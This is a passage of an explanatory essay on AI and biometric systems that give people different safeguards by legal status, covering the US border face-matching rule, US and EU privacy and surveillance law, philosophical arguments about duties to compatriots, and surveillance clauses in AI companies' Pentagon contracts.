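# AI systems that give people different safeguards by legal status

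## What tiered safeguards are and how a system applies them

A US citizen and a lawful permanent resident, a foreigner whom the government has authorised to live in the country permanently, get off the same flight at a US airport and face the same camera. Under U.S. Customs and Border Protection's federal rule, *Collection of Biometric Data from Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), the citizen may decline the photograph, and the agency discards any photograph it takes of the citizen within 12 hours of confirming their identity and citizenship. The permanent resident must accept the photograph when the agency requires one, and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, keeps certain records for up to 75 years.

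An AI system has tiered safeguards when it, or the family of systems it belongs to, gives different safeguards to people of different legal status. Legal status is a standing that law or contract assigns to a person. Citizenship is the clearest example, but immigration status, the country someone is in, being a minor or an adult, and the type of account someone holds with a company also count. Chatbots and image generators can have tiers. A company may switch off a feature for users who appear to be in a given country (geoblocking), estimate from behaviour or appearance whether a user is a minor (age prediction), or relax its restrictions for customers who have proved their identity or profession (verified access).

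A tier is a difference in safeguards that somebody chose, usually for a reason. A face matcher that makes more mistakes with children than with adults also treats people unequally, but nobody wrote that difference into a rule, and its engineers would presumably remove it if they could.

### Two kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards protect the person the system acts on, such as a traveller in front of a camera. They include consent, deletion of data, human review and appeal. Others are limits on use, which restrict what the system will do for the person using it through refusals, filters and blocked features. For example, an image generator may refuse a request for something its maker forbids.

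Describing a tier as having "more" or "fewer" safeguards obscures who is affected. If an image generator refuses to edit photographs of real people, and the company lifts that refusal for verified adults, the adult user gains a freedom while the woman in the photograph loses a protection. Her own legal status played no part in the change, and she may never have opened an account. The phrase "fewer safeguards for adults" therefore misidentifies the person exposed to harm. For any tier, it is worth asking whose status the system checks and who bears the consequence. At the border camera both are the traveller, but with the image generator they are different people.

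A single contract clause can both limit a company's use of data and protect the people the data describes. Airlines that run cameras at departure gates for U.S. Customs and Border Protection may not keep the pictures for their own business, and must purge them immediately after sending them to the agency. This safeguard has no tiers because the contract covers every passenger's photograph, so a uniform safeguard and a tiered one apply to the same picture within seconds of each other.

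Children complicate things further, because a filter on a 14-year-old's chatbot account restricts the same user it is meant to protect. The chatbot's maker therefore regards the most restricted account as the best protected, even if the 14-year-old disagrees.

### How a tier is made

Tiered safeguards start with a rule about who gets which protections, often set by a legislature or an agency. Under Article 8 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), an online service that relies on consent to process a child's data can accept the child's own consent from the age of 16 and needs a parent's consent below that age. Member states may lower the threshold to as low as 13, so a 14-year-old may be able to consent in one country but not in another. Rules can also come from contracts, for instance when an AI company bars a government customer from using its model against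 that government's own citizens. A company can also set its own policy, such as reserving a feature for adults.

One system can group people differently for different safeguards. In its 2025 rule, U.S. Customs and Border Protection ended the age exemptions for photographing noncitizens (people who are not citizens or nationals of the state concerned) but kept them for fingerprints, which noncitizens younger than 14 or older than 79 generally need not give at a port of entry. A ten-year-old visitor is therefore treated like an adult noncitizen for photographs but not for fingerprints.

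The system then determines each person's legal status, and so which safeguards apply. Legal status can't be identified from a face or a typed sentence, so the system relies on a proxy, which at the airport is a travel record. U.S. Customs and Border Protection uses the airline's passenger list to build a gallery of existing photographs of the passengers, drawn from passports, visa applications and earlier border crossings. Software turns the new picture into a template, a numerical summary of the face, and searches the gallery for a match. A match brings up the traveller's file, which includes citizenship. If there is no match, an officer or an airline employee examines the passport by hand, and an officer may take fingerprints.

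A traveller's tier depends on the documents they present. A dual national who presents as a citizen of the other country goes through as a foreigner, and the agency keeps the photograph under the rules for foreigners, unless the traveller can produce evidence of US citizenship or nationality. Anyone who claims to be a citizen but fails to satisfy the officer is treated during inspection as an alien, the term in US law for a noncitizen. Any system that sorts people needs a default for doubtful cases, and choosing that default is a policy decision. Here, doubtful cases go into the tier with less protection, whereas a company unsure of a user's age could choose the tier with more.

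Online services use other stand-ins for legal status. An internet address shows roughly where a connection comes from, but not the user's nationality. Users can state their age, truthfully or not, or the company can predict it. An account login shows which contract the user has signed. A telephone number can also serve as a stand-in. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2018), which set out the EU data protection authorities' common reading of the regulation, include the example of a news service that is open only to people in Australia and requires an Australian number from each subscriber. A subscriber who goes to Germany on holiday keeps both the service and the Australian tier, because the number has not changed.

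People may pass through the sorting step without noticing it. Kimery (2026) reports in *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* that the border agency wants cameras that capture faces in motion, so that travellers in Global Entry, its programme for pre-approved passengers, would no longer have to stop and align themselves with a portal.

Once the system has a person's status, it applies the safeguards for that status. At the airport, it matches both travellers' faces in the same way, then starts a deletion timer for only one of the photographs. An opt-out is a cruder safeguard, in which the citizen asks for another procedure and a member of staff compares face and passport by eye. This depends on the staff, and the border agency acknowledges complaints from citizens who said they were inspected further or warned that they could not board for declining the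 camera.

A chatbot or image generator offers more places to put the difference:

- A filter can screen requests before they reach the model, or screen the model's answers before they reach the user.
- A system instruction, which is text that the company places ahead of the user's own message, can direct the model to avoid certain subjects with minors.
- The company can route some users to a separately tuned model, one that it has trained further to behave differently.
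- It can send some people's cases to a human reviewer and leave the rest to the machine.

These mechanisms differ in how dependable they are and how easily outsiders can check them. A timer deletes whatever data it is set to delete, while a system instruction works only as far as the model follows it. Users can see a refusal on their screens, and someone in another country can try the same request and compare, but people photographed by an airport camera can't see whether their pictures have been deleted.

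### One permanent resident under four laws

Designers of a tiered system usually take the line between groups from existing law, but different laws draw it in different places. Four texts are relevant to the permanent resident at the camera: the border rule; the U.S. Code's *Privacy Act of 1974*, which governs the records that federal agencies keep on people; the foreign intelligence surveillance definitions in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title; and the GDPR.

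| Law | Whom the fuller protection covers | A US permanent resident |
|---|---|---|
| Border rule of U.S. Customs and Border Protection | US citizens and other US nationals | Outside: the agency processes this person as an alien |
| Privacy Act | An "individual": a US citizen or a lawful permanent resident | Inside |
| Surveillance definitions in the U.S. Code | A "United States person": citizens, lawful permanent residents, and certain companies and associations | Inside |
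| GDPR of the European Union | People whose data an organisation processes through its activities in the EU, and people in the EU whom an outside organisation serves or monitors | Inside or outside, depending on the service and often on where the person is; nationality makes no difference |

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses the definition in immigration law, where an alien is any person who is not a citizen or national of the United States, so permanent residents are included. That definition suits decisions about who may enter the country, but Congress drew a different line for government files in the Privacy Act. A permanent resident delayed by the camera process is therefore an alien for the photograph and an "individual" under the Privacy Act. CBP recommends the Act's access provisions as one way for delayed travellers to seek information about their records.

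U.S. surveillance law gives stronger safeguards to "U.S. persons", a category that includes permanent residents on the same terms as citizens. Information about anyone else counts as foreign intelligence if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against threats such as sabotage or terrorism, but information about a U.S. person must be necessary to that ability. The U.S. Code also requires the Attorney General to adopt "minimization procedures", which restrict how agencies collect, keep and pass on private information about U.S. persons who have not consented. For one type of surveillance, which the Attorney General can approve without a judge, agencies may not keep the contents of a U.S. person's communication for more than 72 hours unless they obtain a court order or the Attorney General finds a threat of death or serious injury.

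The U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* use the same definition of a U.S. person. They include Section 702, the power under which US agencies target foreigners abroad. A U.S. person's messages can still be collected if the person is in contact with a target, and analysts may then search the collection using, for example, the person's email address. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *The Value of U.S. Person Queries of FISA Section 702* (2026), a fact sheet defending such searches, lists query restrictions and legal review of every U.S. person query among the safeguards. An analyst therefore has to work out whether an address or telephone number belongs to a U.S. person, much as the border agency does with faces.

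Congress also included companies incorporated in the United States in the definition of a U.S. person, unless they are foreign powers. A firm registered last week is therefore a U.S. person, while a foreign student who has lived in Ohio for six years is not.

The definitions in the Privacy Act and in surveillance law are broader than the border rule for permanent residents but narrower for some US nationals. People born in American Samoa to parents who are not US citizens are US nationals but not citizens. At the camera, U.S. Customs and Border Protection gives them the same opt-out and 12-hour limit as citizens. Read literally, though, neither the Privacy Act nor the surveillance definition includes them, since both cover citizens and permanent resident aliens, and they are neither.

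In European law, by contrast, the preamble of the GDPR extends its protection to people "whatever their nationality or place of residence". Article 3 sets two main tests for when the regulation applies. If an organisation processes data in the context of an establishment in the EU, the regulation applies wherever the person is. If the organisation has no such establishment, the regulation applies when it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The person's location therefore matters only under the second test, although the regulation is often summarised as a rule about where people are. According to the European Data Protection Board, Article 3 determines whether "a particular processing activity, rather than a person" falls under the regulation.

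The Board's examples, applied to the permanent resident, show that one person's protection can change from one service to the next. In Paris, the GDPR applies when the permanent resident opens a city-mapping app that a US start-up offers to tourists there, but not when they open a news app that a US company directs only at the US market. Back in Chicago, they are protected again when they deal with a French company that handles customer data in France. EU citizenship does not itself bring protection. The regulation does not cover German citizens living in Taiwan who bank with a purely Taiwanese bank, or EU citizens whose visa applications Canada's immigration authority examines. By the same reasoning, it does not protect a French visitor at the US camera.

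The GDPR's protections don't depend on nationality, but they have limits that matter for any comparison with the United States. The GDPR doesn't cover national security, and a separate directive governs police work, so it doesn't show how European intelligence services treat foreigners. It also has tiers of its own, since it sets an age threshold for consent.

The definition a designer copies determines whom a safeguard protects. If a company promises that a government customer will not use its model to monitor "U.S. persons", the promise covers permanent residents, but a promise about "US citizens" does not.

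People disagree about tiered safeguards partly over facts, such as whether systems can tell who belongs in which group, whether the people with the fewest protections become the test population for new tools, and whether a weak rule written for one group spreads to other groups. They also disagree about what equal treatment requires. Some hold that a state owes more to its own people, that each country should set its own terms, or that age and proven trustworthiness are fair grounds for different safeguards. Others want the same basic protections for everyone, and argue about how much difference to allow above them.

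## The case for protecting a country's own people first

Most citizens would not call it unfair for their government to pay pensions to them and not to people across the border. Defenders of citizenship tiers apply the same reasoning to photographs, messages and personal data. They argue that a state owes special duties to the people it governs, who in turn support it, so it may give them stronger safeguards than it gives everyone else. Philosophers disagree about where these duties come from, and that affects who counts as one of a country's "own people".

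### Where special duties come from

In *Reasonable Partiality towards Compatriots* (2005), the British political theorist David Miller argues that fellow nationals, like friends, have a relationship that can create special duties. Friends owe each other things they don't owe strangers, and few people think this insults the strangers. Miller holds that a relationship can create such duties if it is valuable in itself, if the duties are part of what makes it the relationship it is, and if it doesn't rest on injustice. He thinks nations can meet these conditions. Their members also pay taxes and accept decisions they voted against, and each can reasonably expect the others to do the same. In his view, a state may favor its own people only once it has respected the human rights of foreigners.

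Michael Blake's *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to national feeling. Blake starts from the idea that everyone everywhere has an equal claim to run their own life. Coercion interferes with that claim, and states coerce people constantly, through police, prisons and taxes. A state therefore owes everyone under its laws a justification they could not reasonably reject, including an explanation of why some of them do worse than others under those laws. It doesn't owe that explanation to people elsewhere, who don't live under its laws, but it still owes them concern if they lack the basic conditions for running their own lives.

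Thomas Nagel adds that a state acts in its citizens' names. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he argues that citizens are both subject to the law and, in a sense, its authors, so they are entitled to ask why it treats them unequally. A state enforces immigration law against foreigners without claiming to act for them or asking them to accept it, so on his account it need not show them that it weighed their interests equally with its citizens'. It need only respect the basic rights that people have independently of any state. This argument comes close to directly defending a border camera that treats foreigners differently.

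Robert Goodin's rival account, in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), treats special duties as general duties assigned to particular people or institutions. Everyone on a crowded beach has some duty to help a drowning swimmer, but they would get in each other's way if they all dived in, so they appoint a lifeguard. Goodin thinks states divide up the work of protecting people in the same way, with each assigned a population to look after. If someone has no state able or willing to protect them, the duty falls back on all other states. The assignment also doesn't give a state any licence to harm people assigned to other states.

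Goodin also points out that governments often treat foreigners better than citizens. A government can conscript its citizens and tax their income abroad, but it can't do either to foreigners who have never entered its territory. "Our own people first" is a more natural rule for giving help than for deciding whom a government may harm.

Miller, Blake and Nagel wrote mainly about the distribution of income, opportunity and public services, whereas AI safeguards such as deleting a photograph limit what the state does to someone. A person can accept that Canada need not fund hospitals in Mexico and still deny that Canada may keep Mexican visitors' faces on file for life. A defender of tiered safeguards could reply that visitors ask to be admitted, so the host may attach conditions. Safeguards also cost money and cause investigators to lose leads, and a government may reasonably accept more of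 both losses to protect its own members. These replies are fairly convincing for a tourist but weak for someone whose messages a foreign agency reads from abroad, because that person has not asked the foreign country for anything.

### What American courts allow

US constitutional law gives Congress broad power to treat noncitizens differently from citizens. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a rule limiting noncitizens' access to part of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. They could enrol only if they were permanent residents and had lived in the country for five years. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that, in managing immigration, "Congress regularly makes rules that would be unacceptable if applied to citizens."

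The case supports the border camera's rules less than that sentence suggests. Stevens also wrote that due process protects every noncitizen in the country, including those there unlawfully. The Medicare rule the Court upheld distinguished among noncitizens, and Stevens thought Congress could reasonably decide that a person's claim grows with their ties to the country. A long-standing permanent resident was eligible under that rule but gets the weaker safeguards at the camera.

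*United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) concerned American agents who searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a US warrant while he was in a US jail. The Fourth Amendment protects "the people" against unreasonable searches. Chief Justice William Rehnquist read that phrase as covering members of the national community and others with a sufficient connection to the country, and he did not consider a few days in an American jail sufficient. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority but gave no weight to the words "the people", which has left room for argument about how far Rehnquist's test reaches. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing much as Blake does that a government that holds foreigners to its criminal law owes them that law's protections too.

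Neither case requires a government to treat foreigners worse. They mostly remove a legal obstacle to doing so, and leave Congress and the agencies to justify it.

### The border camera and its reasons

For a flight or ship, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's face-matching system, the Traveler Verification Service, searches only that trip's gallery of photographs instead of the government's entire collection, which makes the search faster and errors less likely. The agency considered checking each face only against the chip in that person's passport, a method some privacy advocates prefer, but rejected the idea because airlines would have to buy chip readers and boarding would take longer. People who walk across the land border appear on no passenger list, so the system compares their faces with the photographs in their travel documents where it can.

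The agency requires the system to recognise at least 97% of eligible travellers and to accept a wrong match no more than 0.1% of the time. According to the agency's own analysis, the system recognises at least 98% and accepts a wrong match 0.02% of the time. It can't match travellers who have no photograph on file, such as first-time visitors from countries whose citizens don't need a visa.

Citizens and noncitizens get different safeguards after the match. The service deletes a citizen's picture as soon as it confirms citizenship, or within 12 hours in exceptions such as a network failure. It can hold a noncitizen's picture in its own cloud storage for up to 14 days, for audits and accuracy checks. The agency also sends noncitizens' pictures to IDENT, the Department of Homeland Security's central biometric database, which keeps certain records for up to 75 years. Citizens who join Global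 Entry for a shorter queue give up the stronger safeguards, because their pictures are sent to IDENT too.

Before the October 2025 rule, the agency could run photograph checks on departure only in pilot programs, at no more than 15 airports and seaports. Now it may photograph any noncitizen leaving from anywhere, including a private boat dock. A noncitizen who refuses risks being found inadmissible or in breach of the terms of their stay.

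One reason the department gives is that Congress has called for an entry and exit system in eight statutes, beginning in 1996. It also argues that names and passport numbers alone can't prove that the person boarding is the person on the list. It estimates that 853,955 people who arrived by air or sea and were due to leave in the 2022 fiscal year stayed too long, or 3.67% of such arrivals. It says cameras can also catch impostors, and the agency counts about 2,000 of them at airports and land crossings. The department expects photographing children to help against trafficking, because the photographs can link a child's records to the same person's records as an adult.

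El Imparcial's *CBP verifica la identidad de más de mil millones de viajeros* (2026) reports that by October 2026 US Customs and Border Protection's camera system had checked more than a billion travellers and detected 600,000 people who had overstayed. The second figure overstates what the cameras add, because airlines already send the government lists of who arrives and who leaves, and those lists alone would have exposed some of the 600,000.

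The department puts the net cost for 2017 to 2029 at between $587 million and $722 million, depending on how heavily it discounts future spending. This estimate covers equipment and waiting time, but the department could not quantify the security benefit or what it calls perceived loss of privacy. Because those are the two effects people argue about, the estimate can't show whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The funding also bears on the membership argument, because fees for employing foreigners help pay for a system that classes them as outsiders. Congress allowed up to $1 billion for the original programme to come from fees on applications for H-1B and L-1 visas, which employers use to bring in skilled workers and transfer staff.

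### What the opt-out figures mean

Very few citizens use their right to decline. In 2019 the agency watched 13,000 travellers at one airport for two days and found an opt-out rate of 0.18%. A longer study in August 2021 found a rate of 0.28% among people leaving by air. In internal records, the rate was 0.13% among citizens arriving by air and 0.21% among those arriving on foot.

These figures don't distinguish people who are happy to be photographed from people who don't know they have a choice. The agency acknowledges that some locations lacked adequate signs or had no leaflets explaining the choice, and that the manual check may be slower. Several members of the public who commented on the draft rule thought the agency was underestimating how many citizens would refuse if they had a fair chance.

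Citizens' low opt-out rate also weakens part of the case for the tier. If permanent residents could decline and did so as often as citizens do, staff would have to check only about three extra passports by hand for every thousand permanent residents. That small burden is a poor argument for refusing them the opt-out. There is a decent argument for refusing it to temporary visitors, because someone who plans to stay on illegally could give their passport to a lookalike, who flies out and creates a false record of departure. The lookalike would have good reason to choose the human check over the camera, and the department cites research on how often passport officers misjudge faces.

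### Does tracking stays justify the tier?

The best defence of the border tier is that visitors must leave by a set date, while citizens may stay for life. The government therefore has a reason to confirm a visitor's departure that it doesn't have for a citizen's, and it can't confirm a departure without knowing who departed. This argument doesn't depend on an American's face deserving more respect than a Brazilian's. It seems right as far as it goes. It justifies a compulsory photograph on entry and another on exit, and it explains why the agency needs to keep the first until it has the second.

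One commenter asked whether the agency could delete the picture and keep only the record that the person came or went. The department answered that it can't, because the statutes require a system that compares biometric data. That is a reason to keep a picture for as long as there is a comparison to make. Read generously, it might cover the life of a visa, or the period for which US law bars an overstayer from coming back, which is usually three or ten years. It doesn't come close to justifying 75 years. For that, the department says instead that it needs to hold the biometrics of "subjects of interest" in immigration, border and law enforcement work. Under that policy, the file on a six-year-old who spends a week in Florida and flies home on time could last until the child is 81.

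By then the purpose has changed from tracking stays to keeping a general archive of identities. If the archive's usefulness to police were enough to justify it, the agency would have the same reason to keep citizens' pictures, since citizens also commit crimes and travel on false papers.

The permitted uses have widened in a similar way. Under the rule, the agency may photograph noncitizens to establish identity "or for other lawful purposes", and other federal agencies and foreign partners can access the pictures with the department's approval. The department says the programme "is not a surveillance program". Kimery (2026), in *US House intelligence report urges CBP to use land border biometrics*, reports that the House Intelligence Committee wants the agency to collect more biometrics at land crossings so that it can track travellers and "build profiles". A defence of the programme based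 on noncitizens' stays can't justify that proposal.

In practice, the agency also still can't reliably record departures. *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system* (McConvey, 2026) describes incomplete exit checks and continuing problems with screening people in vehicles. A tourist who flies into Dallas and drives home to Monterrey may have a photograph on file for decades and no matching picture of the departure that was supposed to justify it.

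The European Union set itself much the same task but chose different limits. Its Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025 under a 2017 regulation, records the faces and fingerprints of non-EU visitors on short stays and calculates whether they have stayed more than 90 days in any 180-day period. It does not cover EU citizens. The system keeps records for about three years after departure for visitors who leave on time, and for five years for those with no recorded exit. Police can also search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. The comparison suggests that a government can look for overstayers without keeping ordinary visitors' faces for most of a lifetime. It is not an argument against citizenship tiers in general, since the EU has one too.

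The European system also leaves out non-EU nationals who hold a residence permit, because they aren't on a short stay with a time limit to track. The same reasoning applies to US permanent residents, whose permission to live in the country has no end date. The department's only explanation for including them is that immigration law defines them as aliens. It could add that permanent residents can lose their status through long absences or certain crimes, but travel dates show long absences. An impostor with a stolen residence card poses the same risk as one with a stolen US passport, a risk the agency handles by matching the citizen's face and then deleting the picture.

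The philosophers' arguments don't support the department here either. Permanent residents live under US law, pay US taxes and depend on US police for protection. They fall inside Blake's group on any reading, and Goodin's division of labour most naturally assigns their protection to the government where they live. Miller's account is the least clear, since it depends on shared nationality, but a person who has spent twenty years in Chicago helps to sustain the country in the way he describes. Permanent residents also meet Nagel's test, because the state expects them to uphold its laws. A membership argument would put them with citizens, as US surveillance law does, and keep the weaker tier for people passing through.

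### Contracts that name Americans

In surveillance the tier is a contract clause, and the strongest argument for it concerns the danger a government poses to its own population.

Anthropic had been selling its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out two uses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, these were "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and the next month he gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. The company refused on February 26.

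Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He supports using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", but considers mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He gives the example of records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can already buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do it for everyone at once. He argues that where such surveillance is legal, the law has not kept up with the technology.

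OpenAI then reached its own deal with the department. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out terms on February 28 that barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" as consistent with existing law. After criticism, the company published stronger wording on March 2 that bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including tracking them through commercially purchased data. Defence intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), can't use the system without a new agreement. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance law as it stood at signing, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The company provides the models only through the cloud and runs the safety checks itself, including classifiers, which are programs that screen for forbidden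 uses. Some of its staff with security clearances also take part in the work.

The choice of noun decides who gets the protection. This is how the three wordings apply on a plain reading:

| Person | "Mass surveillance of Americans" (Anthropic's contract) | "Mass domestic surveillance" (Amodei) | "Domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" (OpenAI, March 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | Covered | Covered | Covered |
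| Permanent resident in Chicago | Unclear | Covered, if "domestic" means inside the country | Covered |
| Noncitizen national from American Samoa, living in Ohio | Probably covered | Covered | Covered, because of the word "nationals" |
| Foreign student in Ohio | Probably not covered | Covered, if "domestic" means inside the country | Not covered |
| US citizen living in Berlin | Covered | Unclear | Arguable, since the term begins with "domestic" |
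| German citizen living in Berlin | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

By adding the word "nationals", OpenAI closes the gap that US surveillance law leaves for American Samoans who are not citizens. Amodei's phrase is the least legally precise of the three, but it could protect the student, who is a few streets away from the citizen and subject to the same police.

Even the people inside the tier may get less protection than it seems to offer. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) focuses on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". When US agencies buy or intercept data in bulk, they generally treat the collection of Americans' data as incidental. He cites the US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the military collected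 sensitive location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any deliberate surveillance. The government has also long argued that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching it afterwards. Under that reading, an analyst could ask a model to search purchased records for Americans without breaching some versions of the promise. Laperruque wants OpenAI to clarify both points, and the contract's mention of "use" of purchased data gives the company some basis for a firm answer.

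### Why a government's own population?

The argument behind these clauses differs from Miller's, Blake's and Nagel's. It concerns the power a government has over the people who live under it, and it need not claim that Americans matter more than Germans or that fellow citizens share a valuable bond. A government can arrest, tax, prosecute and deport these people, and it depends on some of them for re-election. If it can also see whom they meet and what they read, it can find opponents early, intimidate journalists and make itself hard to remove. The US government has far less opportunity to do that to someone in Berlin, who can protest or vote against the German government whatever US officials know about them.

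This is a good reason for a stricter rule at home, but a weaker one for having no rule abroad. It also doesn't quite match the people the clauses name. US officials have more power over the student in Ohio than over a citizen, because they can cancel the student's visa. If surveillance is dangerous because of the power officials have over a person, the student should be among the first protected.

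In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, Irion (2026), a law professor in Amsterdam, objects to putting a country's own people first. She argues that when protection stops at the domestic border, "the rest of the world becomes a legitimate target". She made a similar argument in 2009 about telephone and internet interception, and thinks it was confirmed in 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the agency's large-scale collection of users' data from American internet companies. Governments also hold power over people who have never been their citizens. Irion points to reports that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud to store and analyse millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Those callers had no vote over that military, which makes them more vulnerable than a domestic population.

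The democratic argument can also support protecting some foreigners. If surveillance threatens democracy because officials learn too much about voters and politicians, then spying on another democracy's politicians threatens that democracy. In 2013 the German government complained to Washington that US intelligence might have been monitoring the phone of Chancellor Angela Merkel, the country's elected leader.

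US law gives foreigners abroad some protection, but much less than it gives US persons. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can jointly approve surveillance programmes for up to a year at a time. To obtain foreign intelligence, agencies may target people they reasonably believe to be outside the United States. They may not target a US person anywhere, or anyone they know to be in the country, and they may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading the messages of someone in the United States. A special court reviews the general procedures but doesn't approve individual foreign targets, and the government need not show that a target has done anything wrong. Executive Order 12333 governs much of the collection outside the country and involves no such court approval.

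In 2022, President Joe Biden ordered agencies to consider the privacy of all people, whatever their nationality, and to limit collection to what is necessary and proportionate. Irion notes that the order still stood in March 2026, but questions how much protection it offers under the present administration. A president can also withdraw such an order without Congress's approval.

On Goodin's theory, dividing up responsibility for people works only if each person's assigned state can protect them. Germany can regulate German police and, to some extent, companies that operate in Germany, but it can't inspect what the Pentagon does with a model on a classified network in Virginia. When no assigned state can provide the protection, Goodin holds that the duty returns to everyone, which includes the United States. Irion's proposals fit this view fairly well. She wants binding multilateral rules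 on states' use of AI for surveillance, and thinks the European Union should demand the same safeguards for its citizens' data that Americans have. Her appeal to human rights law belongs to the broader case for protecting everyone equally.

Supporters of the foreign exception argue that a state's most basic duty to its members is to defend them, and that it can't do so without learning about hostile governments and armed groups abroad. They also argue that a ban on AI for foreign intelligence would give an advantage to states that ignore such bans. These are serious reasons to allow intelligence work against particular threats, but they don't justify letting a model build a detailed file on every adult in a friendly country.

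### Whether a company inherits a state's duties

Even if states may favour their own people, it isn't obvious that Anthropic or OpenAI may. Neither company taxes people, imprisons them or passes laws in their name, so the arguments from Blake and Nagel don't apply. Their relationship with customers is commercial, and a subscriber in Berlin pays for the service just as one in Ohio does.

Amodei sometimes writes as if the company did have a national role. He wants AI to defend "the United States and other democracies", and says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is a coherent political commitment, which many of the company's staff presumably share as US citizens or residents. But it doesn't resolve an awkward asymmetry in the February statement. Amodei argues that domestic surveillance can be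 lawful and still unacceptable, because the law hasn't caught up with AI. Yet his condition for foreign intelligence work is that it be lawful, although US law protects foreigners much less and has had no more time to catch up.

Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions would have stopped the Pentagon from watching whole foreign populations. A defender could correctly say that the statement endorses intelligence missions but never endorses surveillance on that scale.

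The membership argument can also support the Pentagon's position. If a state and its members owe each other special duties, the members should decide through Congress and the courts what protection they get, and a software supplier has no obvious standing to add to it. The administration accused Anthropic of trying to take a veto over military decisions. The usual answer is that any supplier can decline to sell for a purpose it thinks wrong, and the government can buy elsewhere, as it did. The courts are now considering whether the government may also punish the supplier.

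On March 3 Hegseth formally found that the use of Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic faced two designations under different laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026), so it sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On September 25 a panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a security risk.

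Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In its petition, covered by Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that letting the ruling stand would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The panel's decision still stood as of his article on November 20. The litigation concerns procurement law and retaliation, so it is unlikely to settle whom a surveillance clause should cover.

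The companies' domestic clause has a better justification than national loyalty. A company that sells to a government can ask which powers that government is most able to abuse, and for the US government these include its power over people in the United States. By the same reasoning, the equivalent clause in a contract with the French interior ministry would protect people in France, including a Moroccan student in Lyon. If the clause in that contract still named only Americans, it would show that the company had been protecting its own country's people all along.

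## The case for letting each country set its own safeguards

In Germany it is a crime to deny the Holocaust or, in most settings, to display Nazi symbols. In the United States the First Amendment protects both. A company that offers one chatbot in both countries can apply the German rule to Americans, apply the American rule to Germans, or follow a different rule in each place. Supporters of national self-government prefer the last option because they think the people who live under a rule should make it. They can hold this view without believing that a state owes more to its own people than to foreigners.

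People in different countries disagree about how far to limit speech, how much privacy to give up and what risks to run, often because of their histories. Someone has to settle these questions for an AI system, because even a chatbot with no policy on Holocaust denial will respond somehow when asked about it. If staff in San Francisco settle them for the whole world, users everywhere are subject to the values of one company in one country. Germans can vote out a government whose speech law they dislike, or challenge the law in court, but they can't vote out a company's policy team. On this view, obeying local law is how AI comes under democratic control in practice.

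Most countries have few other ways to control AI. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement on adapting products to different countries, points out that only a few countries can develop the most advanced models themselves. The rest must use models built abroad.

Governments make the argument too. In September 2026 the US Justice Department backed a court challenge by X, Elon Musk's social network, to a €120 million fine that the European Commission had imposed over deceptive design. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that a Commission spokesman answered that the EU has a "sovereign right" to draft laws that protect its citizens.

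### Adding protection, removing content and withholding a product

Companies cite local law to defend three practices that affect people very differently.

A company may add protection where the law demands it, for instance by letting people object to the use of their data. The company bears most of the cost, and people in other countries lose nothing they had before. The practice also fits well with self-government, since voters who find the protection a nuisance can press their legislature to repeal it.

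A company may also remove content where the law demands it. Readers then lose access to that content, though the removal may protect someone else, such as the person in a faked photograph. Self-government is a less reliable defence of this practice, because a government can use a content law to suppress criticism of itself, including criticism of that law.

Finally, a company may withhold a product from a country altogether. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy until it had made changes the authority wanted. It restored the service about four weeks later, with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. When a company blames the law for staying out of a country, the law may forbid the product, or complying may only cost more than the market is worth.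 Voters weighing up a law need to know which of these is true.

### What X blocked, and where

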